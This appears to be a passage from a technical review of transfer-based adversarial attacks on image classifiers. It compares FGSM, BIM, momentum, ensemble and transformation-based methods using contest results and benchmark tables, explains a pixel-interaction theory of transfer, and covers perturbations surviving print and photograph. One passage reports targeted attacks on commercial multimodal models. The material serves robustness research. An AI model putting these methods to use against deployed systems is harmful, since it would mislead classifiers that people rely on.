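The other top entries support this reading. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, did not describe using momentum. He used repeated sign steps on seven networks, averaged the gradients over small random changes of perspective, and finished within half a point of the winner. At ε = 16, his perturbations fooled two held-out adversarially trained networks on 62.8% and 58.1% of images. Dong and colleagues had reached 37.6% and 40.3% on the same two networks with 20 momentum steps, though with different surrogates and photographs.

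The fourth-placed team took no gradient steps during the contest. Beforehand, it had used eight classifiers to train a network that turns a photograph into an adversarial image. This moved the optimisation to a stage with no time limit.

A time limit also forces a trade-off between the number of steps and the number of models. The 2018 contest allowed ε = 32 but only one second per image. Sharma and colleagues first entered the 2017 winner's attack and had to reduce either the ensemble or the number of steps. They kept all eight models and cut the steps from ten to seven because they expected model variety to matter more for non-targeted transfer. That entry placed seventh in a development round. They then switched to a trained generator, doubled the noise it produced for ε = 16, and won.

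In their own tests, the seven-step attack fooled NASNet, a network outside the ensemble, on 92.9% of images, and the generator fooled it on 100%. Against the winning defence of 2017, the success rates were 69.9% and 100%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the momentum attack, which would probably have done better with more steps.

### The overfitting explanation

Dong and colleagues compare computing a perturbation to training a model, with the perturbation in place of the weights, the surrogate in place of the training data, and other networks in place of the test data. In this analogy, FGSM underfits the surrogate and BIM overfits it. Momentum and more training data often help a model generalise, and similarly, momentum and more surrogates improve transfer.

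Yin and colleagues extended the analogy by replacing momentum with a version of Adam, an optimiser common in training, with steps that shrink during the run. Average transfer over the 12 pairs of ordinary networks rose from 58.3% to 61.7%. The rise matched the prediction, but it is small compared with the gain from momentum itself.

An analogy doesn't say what it is about a many-step perturbation that fails to transfer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, propose that it is the interactions between pixels. If changing pixel A alone raises the loss by 0.1, changing pixel B alone also raises it by 0.1, and changing both raises it by 0.5, their interaction is 0.3. The full definition averages this excess over different sets of other changed pixels. Close to the original image, the interactions (counting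 each pixel's interaction with itself) add up to

δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves.

The proof follows plain gradient ascent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Take a direction in which the loss has slope γ and curvature λ at the original image, and divide a total step size β equally among T steps. The image then moves along that direction by

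γ · ((1 + βλ/T)^T − 1) / λ

Along a flat direction (λ = 0), the attack moves a distance of βγ for any number of steps. With β = 1, γ = 1 and λ = 2, the distance is 1 for one step, 2.6 for ten and 3.1 for a hundred, and it approaches 3.2 as the number of steps grows. A many-step attack thus puts more of its movement into sharply curved directions, where the interactions are.

Suppose the image has one direction of each kind. One step gives a perturbation of (1, 1) and interactions of 2. In the limit of many steps, the interactions are about 3.6 after the perturbation is shrunk to the same L2 norm. Zhang and colleagues prove that interactions in this limit are never smaller than after one step, either at equal total step size or at equal norm. They also prove that momentum leads to smaller interactions than plain many-step ascent.

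These theorems simplify the attack by replacing the loss with its second-order approximation, assuming that the perturbation doesn't switch the network's units on or off, letting the steps become infinitely small, and leaving out clipping and the sign operation. The missing sign operation is the most serious gap for BIM, which moves every pixel by the same α however large the gradient is. In the example, the movement grows because the gradient gets larger along the curved direction and lengthens the next step. Zhang and colleagues argue that tiny sign steps roughly approximate gradient steps in a complex network, but their proof doesn't cover this.

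Linking interactions to transfer also requires assuming that different networks use similar features to recognise a class but often rank different wrong classes second and third. If the surrogate's runner-up for a cat image is "dog", a perturbation that relies on pushing the image toward "dog" is less effective against a network whose runner-up is "horse".

The evidence linking interactions to transfer is better than the assumptions might suggest. On 50 ImageNet images and four networks, larger interactions correlated strongly with poorer transfer. All the perturbations had the same L2 norm, so amplitude cannot explain the result. Adding a penalty on interactions to an attack also improved its transfer, which suggests that the link is causal. But the correlation test varied the strength and form of the penalty on perturbation size. Varying the number of steps would have tested the explanation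 for BIM's poor transfer more directly.

### When more steps do not hurt

The decline in transfer is typical of plain BIM with one surrogate. Many newer attacks randomly transform the image before computing each gradient, and their results look different.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested a momentum attack with more steps. The attack randomly resizes and pads the picture and smooths the gradient. On undefended networks, its success rate was an average of 6.9% higher with 50 steps than with 10. On adversarially trained networks, its success rate first rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that most of the attacks it compared transferred better with more steps, but the gains levelled off after about 20 to 30 steps.

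*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested attacks with up to 400 steps. Its method adds a small opposing perturbation before each gradient to steer the attack toward regions where the loss stays high all around the image. Performance generally rose with the number of steps in both targeted and non-targeted attacks, but the gain depended heavily on the method. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, plain BIM's success rate never exceeded 0.2% at any of five step counts. The new method, combined with a technique that mixes other photographs into the input, rose from 0.6% at 10 steps to 14.6% at 100 and 17.1% at 400.

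A random transformation probably helps because it gives the attack a slightly different surrogate at every step. A quirk of the network that the attack can exploit in one version of the picture may not work in the next, while features that many networks share keep pushing the gradient in a similar direction. Adding steps is then like adding training data, as it is with an ensemble.

Changing the surrogate can also make transfer improve with more steps. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network so that perturbations computed on it would fool other networks. Transfer from this surrogate clearly improved as PGD took more steps.

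*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) runs momentum attacks for 10 steps, because more steps make them worse, and runs the other attacks for 200. It warns that stopping every attack at 10 steps would understate what many transfer attacks can do. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate attacks without access to the model, calls the customary 10 steps arbitrary and recommends comparing attacks at equal running time. In its comparison, two attacks that performed similarly at equal step counts differed much more at equal running time.

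Even with a good method, further steps can stop helping. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept both images and text. The average success rate was 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300, 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the one-point difference between 300 and 500 steps could easily be chance, but the 16-point gain from 100 to 300 steps is much larger.

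### Where transfer attacks stand in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred attacks under shared conditions. For the non-targeted comparison they generally used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16, and ten steps for every iterative attack. The targets were seven other ordinary networks and five defences. Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which inflates the scores of attacks that are strong on the surrogate, so the last column here leaves it out. All figures are percentages of 1,000 images.

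| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average of the 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.6 |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 75.7 |
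| Transformations and random perturbations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 90.4 |

BIM transferred less well than FGSM to all 12 targets, so the older finding that FGSM transfers better still holds for a newer set of networks, including vision transformers such as ViT. But average transfer ranged from 21.7% to 90.4% among the five iterative attacks in the table, which all took ten steps, so the choice of method now matters far more than whether an attack takes one step or ten.

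The newer methods also need more computation for the same ten steps. Wang and colleagues point out that many recent attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the picture at each step, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

FGSM, BIM and the momentum attack all had success rates between 39.7% and 40.6% on the adversarially trained network. The success rate includes every wrong label, so most of these successes are probably pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack.

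### Printing and photographing

Photographing an attacked image can weaken the perturbation, much as changing the model can. In their 2016 paper on physical-world attacks, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures out automatically and fed them back to Inception v3. They held the phone roughly straight in normal indoor light but didn't control the angle, distance or lighting more closely.

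They define the destruction rate as the share of successful attacks that no longer cause an error after such a change. Each experiment used 102 pictures. One set of experiments used pictures drawn at random. Another set used only pictures that the network classified correctly when clean and got wrong with at least 80% confidence when attacked. The table gives destruction rates in per cent, with the number of BIM steps set by the researchers' usual rule.

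| ε | BIM steps | FGSM, random | BIM, random | FGSM, confident errors | BIM, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 12.5 | 40.4 | 5.1 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 33.3 | 52.1 | 14.6 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 32.4 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 61.1 | 71.7 | 49.5 | 80.8 |

At ε = 16, printing reversed which of the two attacks caused more errors. On the original files, the network correctly labelled 36.3% of the randomly chosen FGSM pictures and 28.4% of the BIM pictures. On photographs of the printouts, it correctly labelled 36.4% of the FGSM pictures and 49.0% of the BIM pictures.

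Because a destruction rate counts only attacks that initially worked, each random sample at ε = 16 has only roughly 50 pictures, and the sampling error is about 5 to 7 points. The gap between 12.5% and 40.4% is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the gap between 46.7% and 52.4% at ε = 4 could be.

When confident errors were chosen, FGSM's noise survived printing more often and BIM's less often, at all four budgets. A confident error should have more margin to spare, and this seems to be true for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that BIM often reaches high confidence by subtly adjusting many pixels to one another, and that printing disrupts these adjustments. This resembles the overfitting explanation for transfer. BIM's fainter and finer noise could also explain much of the difference from FGSM. Because the number of steps rises with ε in this experiment, the table can't show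 the effect of more steps at a fixed budget.

To find out which part of the process destroys the attacks, the researchers applied simple changes separately to 1,000 attacked pictures at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM attacks. These changes shift or rescale all the pixels together and leave the pattern of the attack's noise intact. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, which include the targeted attack toward the least likely class. FGSM's noise again survived best, and no change removed every error.

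The runner-up among the defences in the 2017 contest resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, on the theory that this would break overfitted noise. Kurakin and colleagues report that it scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the same adversarially trained network on its own. The defence also flipped some pictures and averaged 30 predictions, so the resizing may not account for the whole improvement.

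In another team's tests, which included perturbations computed on other models, a light median filter hardly changed the error rates of ordinary networks. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a 2×2 block. Noise that fools a second network may depend less on fine detail, so filtering may weaken it less.

Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the camera when they computed their perturbations, so their results are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Averaging each gradient over random changes of angle, size and lighting, much as Huang did with perspective in the contest, should help the perturbations survive. Extra steps might then make printed attacks stronger, as they do for transfer attacks that use random transformations, but the 2016 experiments included no such attack.
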